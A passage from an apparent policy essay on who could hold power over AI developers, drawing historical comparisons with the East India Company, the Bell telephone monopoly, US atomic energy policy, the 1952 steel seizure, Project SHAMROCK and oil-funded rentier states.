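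In China, competition among several strong developers limits their power over customers more than it limits the state's power, because they all need the same regulator's approval. The state has less control over models once developers publish their weights. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship and released the result. People outside China can use that version freely, but a company could not get the permit it would need to offer it to the Chinese public.

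Removing leaders from power has not restrained either government in these disputes. American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, which could rewrite the 2018 law, but the president could veto the change. In China the only person to lose control was Jack Ma. The Chinese state has shown that it can restrain a powerful company, as many Americans want their own government to do, but Chinese citizens have no comparable means of restraining the state.

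## The East India Company and the Bell telephone monopoly

Britain first regulated the East India Company in 1773 but did not take over its government of India until 1858. The United States first settled with the Bell telephone monopoly in 1913 but did not break it up until 1984. Both governments needed the work these companies did, which helps to explain why they took so long.

### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

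Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) explains that the monopoly was insecure because later monarchs licensed competitors when they needed money or had supporters to reward. The Company defended itself by lending the government large sums, and sometimes by bribery. Robins's *The Corporation That Changed the World* describes a parliamentary inquiry of 1695, which found that the Company had spent £80,468 in one year to win a new charter. The president of the king's council had received £5,500. MPs prepared to impeach him, but the king ended the session before they could start.

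The charter also allowed the Company to found colonies and wage war. Its first war against the Mughal Empire, which began in 1686, ended in defeat and a fine. According to Parker (1977), the directors in London opposed their employees' territorial ambitions until the mid-eighteenth century, when the Mughal Empire was weakening and competition with the French drew the Company into fighting. Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey for the Company in 1757. In August 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

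Before then, the Company had shipped silver to Bengal to pay for cloth. Now it could pay with Bengal's own taxes, and the silver shipments stopped within a year. Annual tax collection rose from £606,000 just before the grant to a peak of £2.5 million two years later. Clive told his agents in London to buy Company shares before the news arrived there. Shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, and the government demanded £400,000 a year. By 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's.

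From August 1769 to January 1770 the rains failed in Bengal. Mughal rulers had responded to earlier famines by cutting taxes, banning food exports and handing out food. The Company kept collecting the land tax and raised the rate, while some of its employees bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about half a per cent of what it collected in a year. Estimates of the death toll range from 1.2 million to 10 million, in a population of around 30 million.

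Robins calls the famine man-made. Drought started it, but a ruler accountable to Bengalis would have found it hard to raise their taxes while they starved. The British government was also poorly placed to object, because it kept taking its yearly payment from the Company. Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry about a similar conflict of interest if the US government comes to profit from AI companies.

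In 1772 the Company ran out of money. Bogart attributes this mainly to the cost of its wars in India and partly to the government's demands for payment. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to help it sell its surplus tea by shipping directly to America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party. The Company repaid the loan in 1777, but the conditions Parliament had attached to the rescue gave the state its first regular hold over how the Company governed India.

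### Eighty-five years of partial control

| Year | What Parliament changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Asserted the state's ultimate authority over the Company's territory; created a governor-general with a council of four | Its trade, its army and the government of Bengal |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, six government appointees who could direct the Company's policy | Its trade, its army and daily administration |
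| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | Its monopoly of trade with China, mostly in tea |
| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and the Company's trading business | The government of India, with dividends paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | Little more than its name, until 1874 |

The first two steps, summarised in UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, gave ministers a great deal of control without changing who owned the Company. The Company lost its trading privileges in the same half-century that it became the dominant power in India (Philips, *The East India Company 1784-1834*, 1940). Parliament was more willing to take away the Company's trade, which British merchants wanted for themselves, than its power over Indians.

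Many of the MPs who regulated the Company also owned shares in it. In DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), the historian William Dalrymple writes that around 40% of MPs were shareholders at the time of the rescue. In Open's *The First Predator*, he writes that nearly a quarter held stock when they voted that the Bengal tax rights belonged to the Company and not to the Crown. Shareholding MPs had one good reason to support regulation, since employees who traded on their own account were taking profits that might have gone into dividends, but they had no such reason to want lower taxes in Bengal.

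Bogart instead counts the MPs who represented the Company's interests. There were 57 in 1784 and 101 in 1805, about 15% of the House of Commons. In 1783 Charles James Fox, who led the government in the Commons, proposed a bill to put the Company under tighter state control. The Company's directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, and the government fell. The weaker Board of Control followed a year later. This was a more direct form of capture than most economists describe, because the industry had its own members in the legislature.

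Ministers also needed the Company. In the talks that led to a new charter in 1781, the prime minister, Lord North, asked it for a loan of £2 million and threatened to end its monopoly if it refused. He settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the Company never paid in full. A government can't easily threaten to close a company that it relies on in a war, and Britain was then fighting France while the Company paid for the army that defended India.

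The 1813 reform succeeded partly because the Company's charter expired on a fixed date, so Parliament had to decide whether to renew it. Manufacturers and merchants, led by Manchester and Liverpool, had grown richer since the last renewal and sent 130 petitions for open trade. The Company also had few allies in government. In April 1812, 57% of its MPs sided with the government, but after an assassin killed the prime minister and the country held an election, only 28% did. Opponents of a powerful AI company would likewise find it easier to organise around a licence that expired than around one that lasted until someone revoked it.

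### What the Crown takeover changed for Indians

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and the fighting killed hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament responded by abolishing Company rule. A minister in London answered to Parliament for governing India, and the Company's directors lost their say in it.

This made the government of India more accountable to British voters. But Indians had no seats in Parliament and could not vote out the minister or the viceroy who governed for the Crown, just as they could not vote out the Company's directors before. Dalrymple wants governments to restrain today's technology companies and treats 1858 as proof that they can, but he concedes that the exploitation of India continued "much as before".

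Famines also continued under the Crown. One struck in 1877, almost twenty years after the Company lost power, and another struck Bengal in 1943. Cornelius Walford, who worked in India during the 1877 famine, counted 34 famines in 120 years of British rule, compared with 17 on record in the previous two thousand years. Older records are surely less complete, so the comparison overstates the difference.

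The takeover also changed less than it might have because ministers had directed the Company's policy since 1784 and so already shared responsibility for how it ruled. Moving its powers to the state would have protected Indians only if they had gained some way to refuse or remove their rulers, and they did not fully control their government until independence in 1947.

Nationalising an American AI company would leave people in other countries in a similar position, though most of them have far less at stake today. The company would answer to American voters, but a Kenyan or Indonesian who depended on its models would have no more say than before, and might no longer be able to appeal to the US government against the company.

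### Bell before and after federal operation

The Bell System was a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). In the early twentieth century it bought up competitors and refused to connect many of the rest to its long-distance lines. The Justice Department threatened an antitrust case, which AT&T avoided in 1913 by agreeing to sell its controlling interest in the telegraph company Western Union and to let independent telephone companies use its long-distance network.

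That settlement helped independent companies survive, but most of them served places where Bell did not compete. In 1921 Congress allowed AT&T to buy competitors again with a regulator's approval, on the theory that local telephone competition had no benefits. The theory was partly reasonable, because two networks meant two sets of wires down the same street, and a shop might need two telephones to reach all its customers.

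Between the two decisions, the federal government controlled the whole system for a year. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress let President Wilson take over the country's telephones and telegraphs, and he put them under the Post Office from August. Bell's managers kept running the network, and the government guaranteed the company's dividends. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had long favoured public ownership, introduced a charge for connecting new telephones and raised long-distance rates. State regulators objected, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that federal control overrode their power over prices.

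During that year, telephone users had the same managers but lost the protection of their state regulators. The experiment was short and took place in wartime, and a permanent public owner might have behaved differently. It still shows that a national takeover can remove checks at lower levels of government.

### The patents of 1956

By the 1950s Bell controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from another Bell company, Western Electric, which made over 90% of the telephone equipment in the country. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, Bell's parent company, and to split Western Electric into three competing companies.

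The Defense Department intervened to protect Bell. The company's research arm, Bell Labs, had developed radar during the Second World War and now operated Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the department's support, Bell got the case suspended in 1952 because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office, the attorney general invited Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". The defense secretary wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would harm the country's vital interests. Bell proposed licensing its patents, and the government settled on roughly those terms in January 1956.

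The settlement was a consent decree, a set of terms that both sides accept and a court enforces. It did not break up Bell, but it barred the company from any business outside telecommunications and required it to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. Three large companies that already exchanged patents with Bell were excluded. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" as a way of ending the monopoly.

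Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the free patents did some good, though not in the area the government was targeting. They used citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions, because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it draws on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents held by others, matched for year, technical field and number of citations received by 1949.

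From 1949 to 1954 other companies cited both groups of patents at nearly the same rate. They began to cite Bell's patents more often than the others in 1955, when a settlement was in sight, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. That timing makes it likely that free access caused the increase. Patent examiners add some citations themselves, so the measure is noisy, but they had no obvious reason to favour Bell's patents in just those years.

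| Who built on Bell's patents, or where | Change in citations over the first five years |
|---|---|
| All other companies | Up 17%, or about 1,000 citations |
| Start-ups and individual inventors | Up 32% |
| Large, older companies | Up about 6% |
| Telecommunications equipment | No increase found |

Watzinger and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Bell had to share the transistor, among other inventions, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust suit with helping to start the commercial chip industry. Watzinger and colleagues kept their central finding in the version published in 2020, which reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

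The result was different for telephone equipment because Bell was also the customer. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone, but Bell's local companies would not buy it or connect it to their lines.

Forethought has proposed a similar rule for AI, which would require a dominant developer to sell its rivals the weights of models somewhat behind its best. Bell's experience suggests that this would help a start-up making medical software more than one trying to replace the dominant developer. Google, for instance, offers its AI through its own search engine, phone operating system and cloud business. A competitor with an older Google model would still lack those routes to customers unless the law also required Google to open them to rivals.

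The policy would also be harder to apply to weights than to patents. A patent then lasted 17 years, but a model can lose most of its commercial value in months, so developers would have to keep sharing new ones. Sharing a powerful model could help criminals as well as competitors, which was much less of a worry with a patent on a telephone switch.

### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and this time insisted on splitting the company. The Defense Department objected again because the armed forces relied on Bell's network, but in 1981 the official in charge of the case refused to drop it. AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved it that August. On 1 January 1984, Bell's local companies became seven independent regional ones. AT&T kept its long-distance service, its factories and most of its research, and could now enter the computer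 business.

The split dealt with the weakness of the 1956 decree, because a regional company with no stake in Western Electric had no reason to refuse a better or cheaper telephone from another maker. It also avoided putting the network under government ownership. But it came ten years after the suit was filed and 35 years after the first attempt to separate Western Electric. The regional companies then merged with one another over the next two decades, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

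### How well the comparisons fit AI

Speed is the most worrying difference between the Company's case and advanced AI. News of the Bengal tax grant took eight months to reach London, and the directors had trouble controlling people so far away. In 1766 the directors ordered Clive and his colleagues to close their private monopoly in salt and other goods, but the council in Calcutta kept it going until September 1768. Conquest was also slow, though, so Parliament could fail to control the Company several times and still have a chance to try again.

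*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI developers are following the East India Company's path from trade to government at the speed of an internet request. That overstates what they do now, since none of them collects taxes or runs courts. The concern about timing is sounder, because the leading developers are so close together that a ten-year lawsuit against one could end long after another had taken the lead. Governments do have faster tools. The administration blacklisted Anthropic within days, but it did so by skipping the notice and evidence that make a court case slow. Making companies wait between generations of models, as Amodei proposes, would give regulators more time without giving up those protections.

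The clearest difference between AI developers and the East India Company is that AI developers, like Bell, have no soldiers. Dalrymple responds that technology companies can already affect wars, citing Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to provide Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly disrupted a Ukrainian naval attack. Musk's SpaceX also develops AI. Still, refusing a service gives a company much less power than the East India Company had with its army of 200,000 men.

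The Company never used its army against Parliament, so the army matters less to the comparison than it might seem. The Company held off British politicians with loans, bribes, shares and votes, and AI companies could use most of those methods without an army. Nor did the Company's army stop the British government from eventually nationalising it.

Competition between companies makes a larger difference at home. The Defense Department protected Bell because nobody else could do Bell's work. In 2026 the Department of War could attack Anthropic because OpenAI was available as an alternative. A government with a choice of suppliers can more easily enforce the law against any of them, but it can also more easily bully them.

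No company has a monopoly on AI, but Gautam Mukunda warns in The Star that this may not be reassuring, since the companies could compete for power with each other and with the state. The East India Company's history gives him some support. In 1698 Parliament awarded the Asian trade to a new company that had offered the king a loan of £2 million, much more than the old one would lend. Some competition followed for a few years, and Adam Smith later wrote that it raised the prices Indian producers received and lowered the prices English buyers paid. But the old company had bought about 15% of the new one's shares, and by 1709 the two had merged.

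Google's stake in Anthropic is of similar size, but modern antitrust law gives the government a way to block a merger, which nobody had in 1709. It is less certain that officials would use that power against a company they needed, since the Justice Department gave way over Bell in 1956.

American AI companies are much closer to Bell than to the East India Company on the last test, the courts. The East India Company ran its own courts in Bengal, and a farmer ruined by its taxes had little hope of a remedy. Even in London, the trial of Warren Hastings, its former governor-general, lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. Bell had to answer to independent judges, one of whom oversaw its break-up. Those judges could decide only the cases the government was willing to pursue, but they also gave Bell a fair chance to defend itself. A company needs that chance to resist a government acting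 in bad faith.

People outside the United States can't count on American courts in the same way. Many of their governments can regulate or ban an American model, and the European Union can impose fines, so they are better protected than Bengalis were in 1770. *The Invisible Charter* is about countries that can't inspect, copy or refuse the AI systems they depend on. For those countries, the East India Company is a closer comparison than Bell, whether a company in San Francisco or the government in Washington owns the systems.

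## When the US government took over atomic energy, steel mills and telegraph records

Britain and the United States took decades to restrain the East India Company and Bell, but the US government has moved much faster when it wanted something strategic for itself. It built an atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and persuaded three telegraph companies to hand over customers' messages for 30 years. The country had working courts and regular elections throughout. The courts stopped the steel seizure within two months, but no court ruled on the telegram collection while it was going on.

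### How Congress paid for the bomb without knowing

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, but private contractors built and operated its main plants. According to an official Department of Energy history (2010), General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, recruited the chemical company DuPont by telling it that the bomb was a high priority for the president and could affect the outcome of the war. DuPont's managers resisted, doubting that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, but they did not refuse the job.

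By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion. Many of the project's workers had no chance to refuse to build a weapon, because they learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Some scientists did know, and in June 1945 a group in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. A government committee rejected the idea, and secrecy kept the scientists from taking their case to the public.

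Officials could not hide the project from Congress completely, because they needed its money. They first used money Congress had given the Army for other purposes, but in 1944 they wanted $800 million more. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that congressional leaders put this sum in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for.

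Other members of Congress could see that something very large was going on. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, describes how the War Department put them off. The department had refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste visit the plant in Washington State, and had turned away Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites. By February 1945 Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson, the under secretary of war, suggested showing Engel rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually visited the Tennessee site. Truman learned about the bomb only after he became president that April.

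The government had good reason to keep the atomic bomb secret from its enemies, but the secrecy worked better against Congress than against foreign spies. According to the Department of Energy, Soviet intelligence had been getting information from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others since 1942, so Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it in July 1945. The project also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

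### Civilian control and the president

In October 1945 two members of Congress introduced a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists who had worked on the bomb organised against it because they disliked the military's role and the penalties for breaking security rules, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004), a report for Congress, the bill also failed because Truman withdrew his support over its severe limits on the president's power to dismiss the people in charge.

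Senator Brien McMahon proposed a commission of five civilians whom the president could remove. Groves opposed the plan and, according to the Nuclear Museum, persuaded another senator to add a committee to represent the military. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, with a government monopoly on atomic research and development.

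The Act settled who would make and hold the weapons, but not who could use them. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the Truman administration kept nearly all the bombs with the civilian commission because it feared that the military might use them too early. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held almost all of them but could not lawfully use them without the president's authorization. The president could order their use without the agreement of Congress, a court or the commission.

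A civilian agency in charge of military AI could have the same gap. It might keep generals from misusing a model but leave the president free to do so, unless someone outside the executive branch could stop the misuse, such as the judges Amodei would give an off switch.

### The committee that knew everything

In the 1946 Act, Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise the commission, with nine members from each house and no more than five of each nine from one party. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most committees could have ten. From 1951, the commission had to wait 30 days before sharing secret atomic data with another country, so that Congress could block the plan. Later laws extended this waiting period to other decisions.

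Davis reports that scholars have called the joint committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. It had the expertise and access that most AI regulators lack. But its members strongly favoured nuclear power and often pressed the commission to expand faster. They also kept what they knew from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served for 18 years on the committee that oversees the armed forces without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

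The commission had a similar conflict of interest. A 1954 law gave it three jobs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: continuing the weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. Strict safety rules could slow the industry the commission was supposed to promote. Critics outside the government made this argument with growing success in the early 1970s. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the commission into a safety regulator and an energy research agency (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, after the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

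Congress could give a committee on AI the same right to information, but the committee should include members who doubt the technology and let other committees see the evidence. Congress could not give it all of the old committee's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one or both houses without passing a law.

### Fifty-five days in the steel mills

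In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he could have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to halt a strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to workers. On 8 April he instead told the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

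The companies sued at once. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a government lawyer told the district judge that courts were powerless to control the president's actions in an emergency. The judge disagreed and ordered the government to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the order while the case continued. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He returned the mills that day, and the workers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

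The majority was less united than the vote suggests. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that Truman had made law, which is Congress's job. But only Black and one other justice thought a president always needs specific authority from the Constitution or a statute to seize private property, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Burton stressed in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that Congress had already given the president at least two other procedures for such an emergency. Truman might have won if Congress had never dealt with the subject.

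Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three levels of that power. The right-hand column below applies them to a president who seizes an AI company.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | If the president seized an AI company |
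|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | The company could argue about compensation, or about whether the president had kept to the law, but would probably lose the company |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | A court might accept the seizure if it followed a disaster, such as a huge cyberattack by AI agents |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | The company would have its best chance of winning, as the steel companies did |

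Justice Jackson placed Truman's steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had already passed laws on how to handle strikes and property seizures, and in 1947 had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes. Congress has passed far fewer laws about AI. A president who took over an AI developer without its permission could therefore argue that Congress had left the question open, which Truman could not. Congress could remove that argument before a crisis by passing a law specifying when the government may take over a developer, for how long, and who must approve it.

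Ackerman suggests that a president might also claim that Congress had already given permission in the Defense Production Act. When Truman seized the mills, that law allowed the government to take some property, but only under conditions he had not met. Those powers lapsed in 1953, so the Act would now give a president much weaker support.

A government can avoid such a case by pressuring a company without seizing it. Anthropic made a similar constitutional argument in 2026 and lost on that point, but it won on other points in the same court.

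### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the Army access to international telegrams. In August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies to let the Army keep reading foreign governments' telegrams. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by senators investigating the intelligence agencies, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union then agreed, provided the attorney general did not rule the scheme illegal. The representatives returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT's president agreed that day on the same condition, and RCA soon joined.

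The companies' lawyers had all advised against the arrangement, later called Project SHAMROCK, because a 1934 law forbade telegraph companies to disclose messages. The executives also worried that the telegraph workers' union would find out and expose them. In some of the companies, only two or three people knew about the arrangement.

In 1947 the companies asked the government to promise not to prosecute them for handing over telegrams. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave them that promise, but warned that it could not bind his successors. The next year he asked Congress to make the arrangement legal. A Senate committee approved the change in a closed meeting, but some members objected, and Forrestal's representative did not want a public debate. The proposal went no further, and the companies kept handing over telegrams. They apparently last asked for assurances in 1949.

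At first Americans had some protection because there were so many telegrams and government staff had to sort microfilm and paper tape by hand. RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the National Security Agency (NSA), which had taken over the project in 1952, could search them by computer for names on a "watch list". From 1967 the list included Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. The companies thought the government wanted only foreign messages, but they never asked what it did with the rest. In the project's last few years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

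L. Britt Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff, spent months in 1975 looking for abuses at the NSA without success. He recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that retired employees complained to him about parking spaces. In May, the committee received a collection of CIA employees' recollections of past misconduct, which mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK that month. According to the NSA, the program no longer produced much useful intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown.

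The NSA gave Snider a proper answer only after a leak to *The New York Times* in August. President Ford then telephoned members of the committee to ask them not to publish, and the attorney general repeated the request in person. The committee voted to publish anyway, mostly along party lines, and Senator Frank Church read the report aloud on 6 November 1975. More than 20 years later, Snider wrote that he knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had voted to override a president and publish information that the president considered classified.

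### The 1978 surveillance law

The committee's work led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, as Democracy Now! notes. After that, to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government usually had to convince a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. A telephone company could ask for legal papers instead of relying on a cabinet member's word. Snider, who stayed in government, says that intelligence agencies and companies began putting their agreements in writing and involving more lawyers.

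The law has several weaknesses. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, and the people under surveillance rarely find out. The law also didn't cover most spying abroad, even when that spying picked up Americans' messages.

A president can also ignore the law for years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without a court order. The public did not learn of this until December 2005. In 2008 Congress let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. It also protected companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier programme, which gave them less reason to refuse the next secret request.

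### What would be different with AI

| What the government did | Which check worked | How long it took | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept atomic energy under the Army | Congress overruled the military | Almost a year after Hiroshima | The end of wartime secrecy, scientists who lobbied, and a president who wanted control for himself |
| Let one agency promote and regulate nuclear power | Congress split the agency | 20 years | Outside critics and public worry about safety |
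| Seized the steel mills | The courts overruled the president | 55 days | Owners who could afford to sue, earlier laws, and a president who obeyed |
| Copied telegrams | A Senate committee exposed it | 30 years | A stray reference in another agency's files and senators willing to defy the president |

Refusal did little in any of these cases. Rivalry helped the Army win over ITT. The only rival to the American atomic monopoly was the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. Its bomb limited what the United States could do abroad but gave Americans no more say over their own government. Removal did not affect SHAMROCK. Five new presidents took office while it was running, and the NSA's former deputy director believed none of them knew about it.

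AI differs from the bomb because private companies build it and sell it to the public. A president could not take over OpenAI without its customers noticing, but could more easily hide the use of a model that the company had never released. Congress might also have less control over the money. The Manhattan Project could not continue without public funds, but investors and customers pay for most of an AI company's work. A secret project that used the company's existing models and computers might need only a small contract, which someone like Engel would be less likely to question than $800 million in spending.

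The steel case is a better guide to an open seizure of an AI company, but a court would find the damage from an AI seizure harder to undo. The government no longer had the mills once Truman returned them, whereas a government that held an AI company for 55 days could give back the offices and data centres and keep a copy of the model weights. A judge would have to block the copying within hours, or later order officials to delete every copy and find a way to check that they had done so. Copying can also help the public, because a government can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

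SHAMROCK is the closest of the three cases to what a government could do with AI now. Chatbot companies store their customers' private conversations, and the government could ask for copies without interrupting the service or taking over the company. AI could also do the reading that the NSA needed analysts to do.

AI companies are better placed to refuse the government than the telegraph companies were, because they have more legal protection and many of their employees follow these issues closely. Anthropic held out against the Department of War in 2026 even though OpenAI could replace it, whereas ITT gave in within days. But the public knew about Anthropic's refusal because the company announced it, and if a company quietly agreed, reporters and judges would have nothing to examine.

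The Church Committee (1975) heard in November that the telegraph companies had decided from the start to keep no documents about SHAMROCK. Congress could prevent a repeat by making AI companies record every government request for customers' data and show the records to an inspector who does not answer to the president.

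## What state ownership of oil did to political accountability

Even the secret Manhattan Project needed money from Congress, but oil has given some governments an income they can collect without the cooperation of many people. A government that owned very profitable AI might be in a similar position, because AI could earn those profits with few workers. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money weakens democracy and whether it matters who owns the oil.

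### How a government can live without taxpayers

Rent is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $15 to find, pump and ship, including a normal return for investors, the other $55 is rent. Scholars call governments that live on such income rentier states. The economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote about them in a 1970 study of Iran.

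A government funded by taxes needs people to earn money and hand some of it over. That gives it a reason to build schools, keep the courts honest and listen when taxpayers complain. A government with enough oil revenue can cut taxes, which removes a common cause of protest, and still pay for police and for jobs for its supporters. It needs less from its people, so they have less to bargain with. The few workers it does need can still put pressure on it. Iranian oil workers went on strike in autumn 1978, and the Shah fled the country the following January.

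Rentier governments vary in how well they treat their people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Omanis got better hospitals but still could not vote out the sultan, and a dividend from publicly owned AI would not by itself give people the power to vote out their rulers either.

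### Does oil block democracy?

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the rentier argument in 2011. They used data on 163 countries, going back to 1800 for some measures, to test whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income rose. This avoids comparing countries like Saudi Arabia and Sweden, which differ in many ways besides oil. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

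Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had left out a control group. The oil countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil democratised much faster. Andersen and Ross also thought that the data's long time span hid a recent change. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then forced the companies to accept new contracts or took over their local operations. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

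| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Countries with little or no oil | Countries with at least $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than double their earlier rate, while the rate for oil producers hardly changed. At the later rates, a country with little or no oil had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years, and an oil producer had about a 29% chance. Oil seems to have helped dictators survive a period when many others fell.

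Andersen and Ross also estimated the size of the effect on a democracy score that runs from 0 to 100. They took account of income, civil war, the spread of democracy in other countries and lasting differences between countries. In one version, each extra $1,000 of oil income per person changed a country's score five years later by

0.121 − 0.508 = −0.387 points after 1980.

The first number is the effect before 1980, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the second is the change after that year. An increase of $2,618 per person, one standard deviation in the data, would therefore lower the score by about one point. When the change is dated to 1984 instead of 1980, the same increase lowers the score by 4.7 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than its size.

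They think nationalisation explains the change but say they can't prove it, because they lacked reliable data on when each country nationalised. Oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s, which would have enriched any government that taxed oil, whoever owned the wells.

### Does it matter who owns the oil?

In their 2010 book *Oil Is Not a Curse*, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal tried to separate the effects of oil ownership from those of oil wealth. They compared five oil and gas producers that had inherited the same Soviet institutions but then chose different forms of ownership. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept state control, Azerbaijan kept state ownership but brought in foreign companies, Kazakhstan relied on foreign owners, and Russia sold much of its oil industry to its own businessmen. Russia's private owners wanted predictable taxes and its officials wanted reliable revenue,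 so both had reason to agree on clearer tax rules, whereas officials in Turkmenistan had no private owners to bargain with.

Jones Luong and Weinthal concluded that the harm usually associated with oil comes from state control rather than the oil itself. But they studied only five countries, and mainly their rules for taxing and spending, which are not a close measure of free elections. Russia's private oil company owners also proved easy to intimidate once the state went after Yukos.

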